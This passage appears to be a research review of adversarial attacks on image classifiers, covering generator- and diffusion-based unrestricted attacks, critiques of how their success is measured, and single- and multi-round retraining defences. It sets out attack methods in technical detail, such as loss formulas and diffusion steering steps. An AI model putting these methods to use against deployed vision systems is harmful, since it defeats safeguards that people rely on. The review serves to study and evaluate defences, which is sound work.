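Adding the loss for realism to the loss for fooling the classifier works badly. While training a generator from scratch, Dunn and colleagues compared the directions of the two losses' gradients on a scale from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). The value drifted towards −1, so a step that made the images more deceptive also made them less realistic. Their remedy had three parts.

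The first approach was to train the generator for realism alone before training it to fool the classifier. Finetuning then starts with a generator that already makes realistic images, so the realism and attack gradients conflict much less.

The second was to multiply the two losses instead of adding them, after passing each through a function that flattens out below zero:

$$L = s(L_{\text{real}})\cdot s(L_{\text{fool}}), \qquad s(l)=\begin{cases}1+e^{l} & l\le 0\\ 2+l & l>0\end{cases}$$

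Suppose the fooling loss for an image starts at 3, meaning that the classifier clearly favours the right label. Lowering the loss to 0 cuts the second factor from 5 to 2. Lowering it to −3 cuts the factor to 1.05, and going on to −6 barely changes it. The function therefore acts much like the floor in the UAN's loss, and most of the remaining improvement has to come from realism.

Even so, the fooling gradient dominated. The classifier soon mislabelled almost every image, but the images looked unrealistic. The third part of the remedy was the attack rate, the probability that a training step uses the combined loss instead of the realism loss alone. The main MNIST experiments used an attack rate of 0.1, so on average nine steps in ten used only the realism loss. With a higher rate, more images fool the classifier, but the images look worse.

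Dunn and colleagues attacked five MNIST classifiers with proven robustness to small perturbations, and asked people to label the images made against one of them, Wong and Kolter's. In the untargeted attack, people confirmed the intended digit for about 80% of the images that fooled this classifier, compared with 90% for a classifier with no special robustness. Ten of the generated digits were chosen because they resembled the training set, but even the closest match between them and a training image differed by 0.838 in at least one pixel. The robustness proof covers changes of up to 0.1.

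The finetuned generator needs one pass per image. Song and colleagues' search takes 100 to 500 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass through both networks. Dunn and colleagues therefore estimate that their method is 400 to 2,000 times faster, not counting the finetuning.

The ImageNet attack started from BigGAN, a large public generator. Within 40 gradient steps, the finetuned BigGAN fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time in an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking about 100 steps to make the classifier give the chosen wrong label to more than 10% of the images. Image quality fell sharply. The Inception Score, an automatic measure that is higher when images are varied and clearly recognisable, typically dropped from 70 to 12. Nobody checked the labels of the ImageNet images, so some of the 99% may no longer show the intended class.

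### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent whole-image attacks use diffusion models. The attacker can leave the diffusion model unchanged and let the classifier influence the denoising steps that turn random noise into an image. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that makes images from text prompts.

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image, given a prompt that names the true class, such as "burger".
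2. Removing all of that noise at once gives a rough estimate of the finished image. The classifier needs this estimate because nobody trained it on noisy images.
3. The software gives several transformed copies of the estimate to the classifier, averages the outputs, and computes the gradient g that would make the wrong label, such as "banana", more probable.
4. It scales g to length 1 and subtracts it from the predicted noise:

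$$\hat\epsilon \leftarrow \hat\epsilon - s\,\beta(t)\,g$$

5. The diffusion model removes a little of the adjusted noise and moves on to the next step.

Here β(t) is the noise level at step t, and s sets how strongly the classifier influences the image. Subtracting g from the noise leaves more of the "banana" direction in the image. The process takes 200 steps, and the classifier begins to influence the image only after the noisiest ones.

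Steering alone often adds only a small perturbation to the image. Collins and colleagues suggest that this is because the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural images while the classifier pushes it towards the nearest point with the wrong label, and such points lie very close to natural images. The burger comes out almost the same as it would have without steering, except for a faint pattern that fools one classifier. The transformed copies in step 3 counteract this, because small perturbations often stop working once the image is rotated, cropped or shifted.

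NatADiff also mixes in a second prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger", with a weight of 0.2. It does this because ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain features associated with the wrong class. At some steps, the software adds noise back and denoises again to repair the image. If the classifier does not give the finished image the wrong label, the software raises the steering strength and the weight of the second prompt and tries again. An image takes about 103 seconds to generate.

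Collins and colleagues used ResNet-50 to steer the process and chose wrong classes similar in meaning to the true ones. ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.3% of the images, and eight other classifiers mislabelled between 45.3% and 72.1%. The two of the eight that had gone through adversarial training mislabelled 65.3% and 66.8%. PGD perturbations made on ResNet-50 caused errors on at most 11.8% of images in any of the eight classifiers.

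Other diffusion attacks differ mainly in where they apply the steering. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the earlier AdvDiff steers both the denoising steps and the choice of starting noise. *ScoreAdv* (2025) completes each denoising step, then moves the result along the classifier's gradient. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attack for when the classifier's gradients are unavailable. The attack compares the noise the diffusion model predicts for a competing class with the noise it predicts when given no class. The difference gives a direction towards the competing class, and the attack combines this direction with updates based on the classifier's answers to queries.

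An attack that uses a diffusion model is not necessarily unrestricted. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) alters an existing image during a few denoising steps and keeps the change within a pixel budget of 4/255 to 16/255, so it is a perturbation attack, and its images keep the labels of their originals. Researchers also call some attacks unrestricted that recolour or reshape an existing photograph with no pixel budget, though these do not synthesise an image from nothing. One variant of Song and colleagues' attack adds capped noise to a synthesised image. It is still a whole-image attack, because the cap limits only the noise and not the distance from a real image.

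### Are the "successes" really the classifier's mistakes?

An attacker who keeps only the images that the classifier assigns to a class other than the intended one collects the generator's errors as well as the classifier's. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 digits and draws 10 of them wrongly, and the classifier mislabels 20 of the other 990. If the classifier labels the 10 bad images as the digits they look like, there are 30 apparent successes, and a third of them are generator errors, even though the generator drew 99% of the digits correctly.

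Dunn and colleagues found that some generated images that appear to fool a classifier do not show the intended digit. When they used a generator not finetuned against the classifier, people confirmed the intended digit for only 66% of the apparent successes. Finetuning raised the share to 80%. It also produced far more images that fooled the classifier, so most of the additional successes were genuine. But about one in five apparent successes was still wrong, and a defender who retrained on them would add these images to the training data with the wrong label.

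An average across classes can also hide poor results for one class. In Song and colleagues' test on Wong and Kolter's classifier, workers confirmed more than 80% of the images for every digit except 1, where they confirmed 57.3%. On the other classifier, they confirmed 48.3% of the images for 1, so more than half of those apparent successes were not recognisable as 1s.

On MNIST, then, the objection reduces the success of these attacks by only a tenth to a fifth. Further support comes from the images that Song and colleagues made against an adversarially trained classifier. After they removed the images that people had rejected, an ordinary ResNet classified 92.7% of the rest correctly, so the digits were readable and the errors were largely specific to the classifier under attack.

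The objection is stronger on ImageNet. Collins and colleagues count every mislabelled image as a success, but their own comparisons suggest that some would be mislabelled without any attack. When they steered Stable Diffusion towards randomly chosen wrong classes using ResNet-50 alone, without the second prompt, the eight other classifiers mislabelled 26% to 35% of the images, compared with only 3% to 11% of real photographs. Steering of this kind mostly adds small perturbations, and PGD's small perturbations hardly transferred. Many of the generated images were therefore probably mislabelled because they did not clearly show the requested class or looked unlike the classifiers' training photographs.

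A picture made from the two-class prompt "banana and burger" may contain a banana, in which case "banana" is a correct label. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) excludes this kind of false success by requiring an original image that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier got right before the attack. That rule cannot apply to an image with no original, so people would have to judge whether the classifier's label also fits. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible flaws inflated one result, for targeted attacks steered by a large vision transformer.

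Some of Gibson and colleagues' ImageNet images are clearly misclassified. For example, the classifier labels images of a stingray in open water "great white shark", which suggests that it relies on the ocean background. The images that an adversarially trained classifier labelled "goldfish" are harder to judge, because they mix orange colouring and fin-like shapes with petals and feathers.

An image that people can label correctly may still not look genuine. When Dunn and colleagues hid one generated digit among nine real ones, people failed to pick it out about 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if it were indistinguishable. Song and colleagues showed workers one real digit and one generated to attack Wong and Kolter's classifier, and the workers identified the generated one 78.2% of the time. PGD needed a perturbation budget of 0.2 to fool that classifier about as often, and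 workers identified its images 87.6% of the time.

Newer generators still leave visible signs. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate ImageNet photographs altered by three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks, and people noticed the changes made by all six. The study did not include images generated from scratch. Dunn and colleagues count any recognisable image that the classifier gets wrong as adversarial, even a strange-looking burger, while Song and colleagues also require the image to look realistic. The stricter definition matters when a person will see the image before the classifier's decision takes effect.

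## What does one round of retraining restore?

After one round of retraining, a classifier labels stored attack images almost as accurately as ordinary ones. Its accuracy under a new attack varies much more. Thakur and colleagues ran one round with each of four attacks on two datasets, and the fooling rate of the new attack after retraining ranged from 13% to 99%.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier, a VGG-16, had a clean accuracy of 92.37%. They also trained a ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and its clean accuracy was 72.42%. The attacks were GAP's universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255, FGSM with a budget of 0.07, DeepFool, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear near the current image, takes the shortest step that would change this approximation's label, and repeats until the classifier's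 actual output label changes. Carlini-Wagner optimises a small perturbation for each image to produce a chosen wrong label, in this case the one to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability.

The table shows the results when the training data contained equal numbers of ordinary and attack images.

| Dataset and attack | Fooling rate before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on stored attack images | Fooling rate of second attack |
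|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GAP | 82% | 92.25% | 91.09% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 92.82% | 92.45% | 90.24% | 44.72% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99% | 92.02% | 90.13% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 92.37% | 90.80% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet, GAP | 92% | 72.4% | 66% | 22% |
| TinyImageNet, FGSM | 98% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 48.13% |
| TinyImageNet, DeepFool | 99% | 72.42% | 71% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 72.11% | 70% | 99% |

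Thakur and colleagues attribute the differences to access to gradients. FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner compute new perturbations from the retrained classifier's gradients. FGSM does worst of the three, they suggest, because it is so simple.

The 99% results may understate the benefit of retraining. Carlini-Wagner, like DeepFool, has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it might have needed larger perturbations to fool the retrained classifiers. That would be an improvement, but the paper does not compare perturbation sizes before and after retraining.

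Retraining against GAP on CIFAR-10 worked better with more attack images. The fooling rate after retraining was 13% with 50,000 attack images, 16% with 25,000, 24% with 12,500 and 26% with 9,000. Accuracy on stored images changed less, falling from 91.09% to 86.64%. On TinyImageNet, 25,000 attack images worked almost as well as 100,000, with fooling rates of 24% and 22%. FGSM's fooling rate on CIFAR-10 also changed little, rising from 44.72% with the most attack images to 47.8% with the fewest.

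### Did retraining defeat black-box attacks?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks still work after retraining and black-box attacks do not. They add that retraining is an easy defence because real attackers rarely have continuous access to a classifier's gradients. GAP is the only attack in the study that they class as black-box, so their conclusion about black-box attacks depends entirely on it.

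That classification is doubtful, because training the GAP generator requires the target classifier's gradients. Poursaeed and colleagues use "black-box" for a different case, in which perturbations trained on one network fool another.

A real test of retraining requires training the GAP generator again, against the retrained classifier. It is unclear whether Thakur and colleagues did this, because their term "re-attacking" could mean training a new generator or reusing the old one.

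Their explanation of the FGSM result suggests that they reused the earlier GAP generator. They say FGSM fooled the retrained classifier more often than GAP because FGSM had access to the new gradients, but a GAP generator trained again in the usual way would have had access to them too.

The second attack appears to have at least used new images. With 9,000 attack images in the training data, the retrained classifier mislabelled 9.5% of ordinary test images and 13.4% of stored attack images. If a perturbation changes an image's label, at least one of the two labels must be wrong. The stored images could therefore have changed at most 22.9% of the labels (9.5% + 13.4%), less than the reported fooling rate of 26%. One explanation that fits both clues is that the old generator produced a new perturbation, perhaps from a different random pattern.

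If so, the drop from 82% to 13% shows that the classifier resists an attacker who has not adapted to it. That resistance is useful against someone who keeps reusing an old generator, but the drop does not show that retraining defeats black-box attackers, who can train a new generator on an updated substitute.

### Where the labels come from

The defender also needs correct labels for the attack images. Thakur and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbour method on GAP images, giving each one the label of the closest known image. To save time, they first compressed each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 300, and each TinyImageNet image from 12,288 to 2,000. The method correctly labelled 98.29% of the CIFAR-10 images and 98% of the TinyImageNet images.

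Accuracy this high probably means the known images included the unaltered originals, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to classify new CIFAR-10 photographs. Two pictures of dogs may have hardly any pixel values in common. If an attacker altered their own photograph, a defender would not have the original to match it to.

The method also needs attack images that stay close to their originals. The same three researchers later designed a generator whose images do not.

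### A generator designed to survive retraining

In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2021) argue that retraining works against most attacks because the attack images cluster in a small region of the classifier's feature space, which the classifier can learn to recognise. AdvFoolGen is meant to spread its images more widely.

1. The software adds a fourth channel of faint random noise to the three colour channels of an original image.
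2. An encoder turns this input into the means and variances of a set of normal distributions.
3. The software draws random numbers from those distributions.
4. A decoder turns the numbers into a complete three-channel image.

The generator's loss has four weighted parts. One keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, one penalises pixel distance from the original, and one comes from a discriminator, as in a GAN. The fourth is a fooling loss meant to move the image towards the two classes the classifier considers least likely, so that it ends up near the boundary between them. (The published formula for this part has a minus sign that would push the image away from both classes, which is presumably a misprint.)

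The perturbation has no cap, and Ding and colleagues say the changes are obvious to the eye. They also say the images mix features of three classes and that people would label them inconsistently. Many of the images may therefore not be adversarial in the strict sense, because a person could not tell which label is correct.

This made retraining difficult. When the defender gave each AdvFoolGen image its original's label, the retrained CIFAR-10 classifier labelled only about 25% of such test images correctly, and its clean accuracy fell significantly. Adding ten classes, one for the altered version of each original class, worked no better. But with a single additional class for all AdvFoolGen images, the classifier recognised about 95% of them, and its clean accuracy fell only from 92.42% to 88.05%. Ding and colleagues used this version for their main results.

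AdvFoolGen's fooling rate was between 68.5% and 78.4% before retraining and between 27.3% and 58.1% afterwards, depending on how long the generator had trained. The corresponding rates after retraining for the older attacks were all below 10%. But that comparison is unfair, as the earlier results from Thakur and colleagues show:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fooling rate before | After retraining, in Ding and colleagues | Error on stored images, in Thakur and colleagues | Second attack, in Thakur and colleagues |
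|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 8.91% | 8.91% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.82% | 9.76% | 9.76% | 44.72% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.87% | 9.87% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 9.2% | 9.20% | 99% |
| AdvFoolGen | 68.5–78.4% | 27.3–58.1% | – | – |

The third and fourth columns are identical, even though the two papers name different classifiers, VGG-19 and VGG-16. The low rates for the older attacks are therefore error rates on stored images. In a second attack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both reached 99%, well above AdvFoolGen's rate.

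Two other choices favoured AdvFoolGen. The defender trained on 5,000 of its images, compared with 50,000 for each older attack. An AdvFoolGen image also counted as a success unless the classifier put it in the additional class, so an altered dog still labelled "dog" would count as fooling the classifier.

Ding and colleagues explain why the attack keeps working by the variety of its images. The noise channel and the random draw produce a different set each time, and generators saved at different points in training produce sets that do not fully overlap in the classifier's features. A classifier that has learned one set can therefore fail on another. This would explain how classifiers could recognise 95% of AdvFoolGen images and still be fooled by up to 58%, if the 95% refers to images from the same generator as the training images. Adding images from more generators did not solve the problem,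 because accuracy on both ordinary and AdvFoolGen images fell significantly.

The paper does not describe training AdvFoolGen again on the retrained classifier. A generator trained that way might do better still.

### Testing on stored images

The comparison in *AdvFoolGen* shows that testing on stored images can make a defence look much better than it is. Running a fresh attack on test images not used in the retraining is a way to check for this.

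In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested a defence by Na and colleagues that resembles a single round of retraining. Na and colleagues train one classifier, compute attack images against it with an iterative method, and train a second classifier on a dataset that includes those images. A new attack reduced the second classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15%, at a budget of about 4/255. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with fresh PGD images at every update kept 47% accuracy at twice that budget.

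### Label leaking

A retrained classifier can also do well on new attack images by predicting the label from the perturbation instead of from the object in the picture. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken, so its perturbation contains information about that label, and a classifier trained on many FGSM images can learn to use this information.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, called this label leaking. They trained an Inception-v3 classifier on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-altered ImageNet images. Attacking it using FGSM with a budget of 8/255 raised its accuracy from 76.6% on ordinary images to 88.7% on the altered ones.

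Researchers can check for this effect by using an attack that doesn't depend on the correct label. The attack can use the classifier's own prediction instead, or move the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. When Kurakin and colleagues used the second method for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on ordinary images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

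Label leaking can occur without raising accuracy on attacked images above accuracy on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an MNIST classifier from the paper that introduced FGSM and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. They counted a label as leaked if the classifier got the image right when the attack used the correct label but wrong when it didn't. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused far more errors than leaking prevented.

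The risk of leaking the label depends on the generator's design. Hamm and Mehra's AttNet receives the correct label as an input, so its perturbations could reveal that label. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it cannot reveal any image's label, though a classifier can still learn to ignore that one pattern.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a classifier's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial images, even though such images still exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. Values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. FGSM then leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising the value from 110 to 118 makes it round to 128, which could change the label.

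Gradient masking also affects generators, because the gradient used to train them passes through the classifier. A defender who trains a new generator and sees it fail may have only hidden the gradient, without making the classifier more robust.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Some used operations with no useful gradient, such as the rounding above. Others added randomness, or passed the image through so many steps that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For operations with no useful gradient, they ran the defence normally in the forward direction but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation. In the rounding example, the attacker could treat the rounded value as equal to the original.

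They also list five signs of masking:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A classifier that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it does not cover every case. A better check is to attack the classifier with substitute gradients or with a method that needs no gradients.

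*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case, though the defence was image compression, not retraining. A neural network called Hyperprior compressed and reconstructed each image before a ResNet-50 classified it. White-box PGD at 4/255 left accuracy at 78.8%, about the same as with no attack. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compression and attacked with its gradients instead, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%. In the original attack, random numbers worked about as well as Hyperprior's real gradients, so the real ones had been useless to the attacker.

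### Weak fresh attackers

A new attack with usable gradients can still fail because it stops too early or is too simple. Kurakin and colleagues trained another ImageNet classifier on single-step attacks aimed at the least likely class. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under a new single-step attack of the same kind, compared with 27.2% for a classifier without adversarial training. Under an iterative version of the attack, the figures were 3.0% and 1.8%, so almost all of the gain depended on the attacker taking only one step.

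The number of steps in an iterative attack also matters. Räber and colleagues tested another compression defence, CRDR, at 8/255. In its high-realism setting, accuracy was 24.4% under ten steps of PGD, 8.9% under 100 and 6.5% under 400. Accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so the 400-step figure may also be too high.

Evaluators can check a robustness result by giving the attacker more computation until its success rate stops rising. For a generator, that means longer training, several random starts and a larger network. Running PGD on the same classifier is also useful, because a generator that does much worse than PGD is a poor measure of robustness.

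More computation may not be enough unless the attack is adaptive, meaning that it is designed with the particular defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attack may still break the defence.

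### Adversarial retraining in a 2026 study

In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) tested retraining on classifiers that sort images into real photographs and the outputs of two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The classifiers used features from CLIP, a public image-and-text network. The attacks used targeted PGD with 40 steps and five restarts rather than a generator. They were meant to make the classifiers label real images as AI-made, AI-made images as real, and each diffusion model's images as the other's.

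The table shows the success rate of whichever of these four attacks did worst.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Lowest success rate at 2/255 | Lowest success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.7% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Retrained on ordinary images | 86.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Adversarially retrained | 82.1% | 90.0% | 100% |

At the smaller budget, attempts to pass off AI-made images as real succeeded 100% of the time against the original classifier and 90% of the time after adversarial retraining. But the success rate for passing off SDXL images as Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 89.0% to 92.7%.

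At 8/255, all four attacks succeeded on every image. The adversarially retrained classifier gave genuine photographs an average score of 0.37 for being real, and gave attacked AI-made images 0.49. Raising the score needed to pass as real would therefore reject many genuine photographs along with the fakes.

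## What happens to accuracy over many rounds?

Over many rounds, retraining usually defeats the latest attack, but a fresh attack regains part or all of the earlier attack's success. In the last round of the main experiments, the error under a fresh attack ranged from a few per cent to more than 80%. The experiments differ in the attacker, its budget and whether the defender keeps images from earlier rounds. Only two of them tested a generator over repeated rounds.

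### Eighty rounds of FGSM on MNIST

Hamm and Mehra ran the longest experiment. They used FGSM rather than a generator as the attacker, and it could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 38/255. Each retraining used equal numbers of ordinary images and images attacked in that round, with none from earlier rounds. FGSM has no parameters of its own, so nothing carries over between attacks, and each one uses only the classifier's new gradients.

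At first, each attack raised the classifier's error rate to nearly 100%, and each retraining brought it back to nearly zero. In later rounds, the attacks raised it only to about 50%, and retraining still removed almost all of that error. The error rate was still rising and falling this way when the experiment ended.

Hamm and Mehra also tested classifiers on attack images from other rounds. For example, they tested a later classifier on the first attack by altering the test images using the original classifier's gradients. An earlier version of the paper and the final version of June 2018 give different figures, and the table shows both.

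| Classifier | Attack images | Error, earlier version | Error, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | First attack (just learned) | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| After round 1 | Second attack (fresh) | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After round 2 | Second attack (just learned) | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| After round 2 | First attack | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| After round 80 | First attack | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| After round 80 | Fresh attack | 44.2% | 4.3% |

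The classifier lost its protection against the first attack almost at once, because training on the second attack largely undid the effect of training on the first. In the final version, it mislabelled 1.5% of the first attack's images after round 1 and 84.1% after round 2.

By round 80 the error on the first attack's images had dropped to about a third, although the classifier had not trained on such images since round 1. Training in the later rounds had therefore also given it some protection against the first attack.

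The attacks also changed. In the earlier version, the original classifier mislabelled every image from the first attack but only 35.5% of those from the eightieth. The late attacks exploited weaknesses that the original classifier mostly did not have.

The error under a fresh attack after round 80 differs by a factor of ten between the two versions. The reason is unclear, but the other figures changed too, so Hamm and Mehra may have repeated the experiment with different settings. In both versions, about a third of the first attack's images still fooled the final classifier. An attacker can reuse old images, so the classifier's error under the strongest attack within the budget is at least 35.2%. A defender who tested only the fresh attack would measure a much lower error (4.3% in the final version).

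The earlier version repeats the 80 rounds at three larger budgets, with a separate classifier for each. The table shows each classifier's error under a fresh attack at four stages. The last column shows the round-80 classifier's error on images from the first attack.

| Budget (−1 to 1 scale) | Before retraining | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 80 | First attack's images, after round 80 |
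|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 13.1% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 97.0% | 87.1% | 8.9% | 65.3% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88.9% | 76.7% | 2.1% | 43.9% |

The first two rounds helped little against a fresh attack at any budget. After 80 rounds, the classifiers trained at the larger budgets had much lower error on fresh attacks, but the errors in the last column are evidence against real robustness. At a budget of 0.6, a fresh FGSM attack with full access to the classifier's gradients caused an error of 2.1%, while images made against the original classifier caused 43.9%. A classifier that makes more errors on old images than on a fresh white-box attack is probably masking its gradients.

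Hamm and Mehra's generator, AttNet, also found errors that FGSM missed. It caused an error rate of 89.7% when trained against the round-80 classifier at a budget of 0.6. Much of the apparent gain from the 80 rounds therefore applied only to single-step attacks.

### The same experiment on CIFAR-10

The final version of the paper also describes 40 rounds on CIFAR-10, again with FGSM. The budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.08 on the scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 6/255 to 10/255. The simple classifier mislabelled 22.2% of unaltered test images.

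| Budget | Fresh attack, before retraining | Fresh attack, after round 1 | Fresh attack, after round 40 | First attack's images, after round 1 | First attack's images, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.6% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 42.5% | 37.0% |
| 0.06 | 79.0% | 56.5% | 59.9% | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| 0.07 | 80.7% | 55.5% | 42.3% | 46.6% | 39.7% |
| 0.08 | 82.3% | 53.3% | 33.8% | 47.0% | 42.2% |

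At the two smaller budgets, the error under a fresh attack was slightly higher after 40 rounds than after one. At the two larger budgets, the error fell by 13 and 20 percentage points over the same rounds. But at a budget of 0.08, the first attack's images again fooled the final classifier more often than the fresh attack's did, so the 33.8% error rate understates how easy that classifier is to fool.

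On CIFAR-10 the classifier kept its protection against the first attack, and its error on that attack's images was five to seven percentage points lower after 40 rounds than after one. It had less protection to lose than on MNIST, because it still mislabelled more than 40% of those images after training on the first attack. The smaller budgets may also have limited how much the attacks could differ. How much a classifier forgets therefore seems to depend on the data and the budget.

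The earlier version, which used larger CIFAR-10 budgets, shows a different problem. At a budget of 0.1, the classifier after 80 rounds mislabelled 22.8% of ordinary images but only 8.6% of freshly attacked ones. The likely cause is label leaking from the FGSM perturbations. Hamm and Mehra mention this risk but say they used the correct labels for simplicity. The same classifier mislabelled 58.7% of the first attack's images. Those perturbations came from a different network's gradients and evidently did not help the classifier in the same way.

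### Twenty rounds against a generator of universal perturbations

Hayes and Danezis borrowed the idea of repeated rounds from Hamm and applied it to their UAN, the generator that turns random numbers into universal perturbations. A paper then under review had reported that adversarial training removes the effect of universal perturbations on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Hayes and Danezis confirmed this for perturbations the attacker had already made. They then tested whether it also held when the attacker trained a new UAN against the retrained classifier.

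The target was VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. In each round they trained a UAN against the current classifier, then retrained the classifier with a loss that combines ordinary and attacked images:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta', y)$$

The weight α sets how much the ordinary images count, and δ′ is the UAN's perturbation. The paper mentions only images from the latest UAN, not stored images from earlier ones. It does not state whether each new UAN started from random parameters or from the previous UAN's parameters.

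Repeated retraining did not bring the classifier's error under a fresh attack close to zero, which Hayes and Danezis reasoned should happen if retraining is a real defence against universal perturbations. After each retraining, the classifier labelled nearly all of the current UAN's images correctly, but the next UAN produced new perturbations that fooled it. Attack success fell by 25% between the first round and the last, by which point neither the classifier nor the attack was improving.

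The paper does not specify whether the 25% reduction is relative or in percentage points. If the first UAN caused the 66.6% error that Hayes and Danezis measured on VGG-19 in their main test, a relative reduction would put the final error at about 50%, and a reduction in percentage points would put it at about 42%. Both are far above the 8.8% error on unaltered images.

After 20 rounds, there were still universal patterns that could fool VGG-19. This is striking because a universal attacker is so constrained. The patterns from one UAN also look alike, so a classifier can learn to ignore most of them. Hayes and Danezis compared pairs of these patterns using structural similarity, an index that equals 1 for identical images, and judged the similarity to be high, though it never went above 0.8 on ImageNet.

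Hayes and Danezis do not describe testing the final classifier on images from the earlier UANs, so their experiment gives no evidence on whether it became vulnerable to those attacks again, as Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifier did to the first FGSM attack.

### Thirty rounds against whole-image attacks

Dunn and colleagues gave the defender more help by keeping every attack image from every round. Their attacker was also the least constrained, because it produced whole images with no limit on their distance from real ones. They used MNIST and the classifier design and settings that Mądry and colleagues had published for a public robustness challenge.

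Each round had four steps.

1. Reset the generator to its state before any finetuning, when it had learned only to draw realistic digits.
2. Finetune it against the current classifier for 5,000 gradient steps.
3. Generate 80,000 images and add them to the pool of training data, which also holds the images from all earlier rounds.
4. Continue training the classifier on the whole pool, with 30 passes through it, until it labels almost every image in the pool correctly.

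After 30 rounds, the attacker had contributed 2.4 million images, 40 times the size of MNIST's own training set.

In the first few rounds, finetuning the generator raised the share of its images that fooled the classifier to more than 80%, and it still did so thirty rounds later. The classifier had learned the stored images almost perfectly, yet 5,000 steps of finetuning produced new images that it got wrong. The generator started from the same point each round, so the late rounds can be fairly compared with the early ones, and by this measure the classifier had become no harder to fool.

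Dunn and colleagues suggest that a generator with no distance limit is unlikely to run out of new kinds of adversarial image. They also say the classifier may well have been able to resist the kinds it had already seen, but they do not report testing it on new images from the earlier generators.

The fooling rate of more than 80% is based on the labels the generator was asked to draw, and nobody checked the images from these rounds. In the main MNIST test, people rejected about one in five apparent successes. If the same proportion of successes were invalid here, genuine errors would make up nearly two-thirds of the generated images. The actual share of genuine errors may be lower, because these rounds used an attack rate of 0.4 instead of 0.1, and a higher rate tends to make the images less realistic.

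Wrong labels may also have weakened the defence. At a rejection rate of one in five, each round would have added more than 12,000 mislabelled images to the pool. The classifier then trained until it reproduced nearly all of those labels, which could have made it worse at recognising real digits of those shapes. A stricter version of the experiment would have people check a sample of the images in every round and remove the mislabelled ones before retraining.

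### Why did retraining defeat the older whole-image attack?

Dunn and colleagues also retrained the same kind of classifier against the attack by Song and colleagues, which searches the inputs of a fixed generator. This time the attack soon stopped working. The classifier trained for 300 gradient steps on batches of 64 attack images, or 19,200 images in all, which is less than a quarter of the number added in a single round against the finetuned generator.

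Their explanation is that Song and colleagues' generator never changes, so once the classifier labels its images correctly, the search can find no more images that fool it. Finetuning the generator lets the attacker produce new images.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the attack and how often the attack images are replaced. The defender made new images for every classifier update when training against the search, as in standard adversarial training, but used a fixed set for each round when training against the finetuned generator. Part of the difference could come from making new images more often. Running the search in rounds, with 80,000 stored images per round, would have separated the two effects.

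### Five rounds with a network that cleans images

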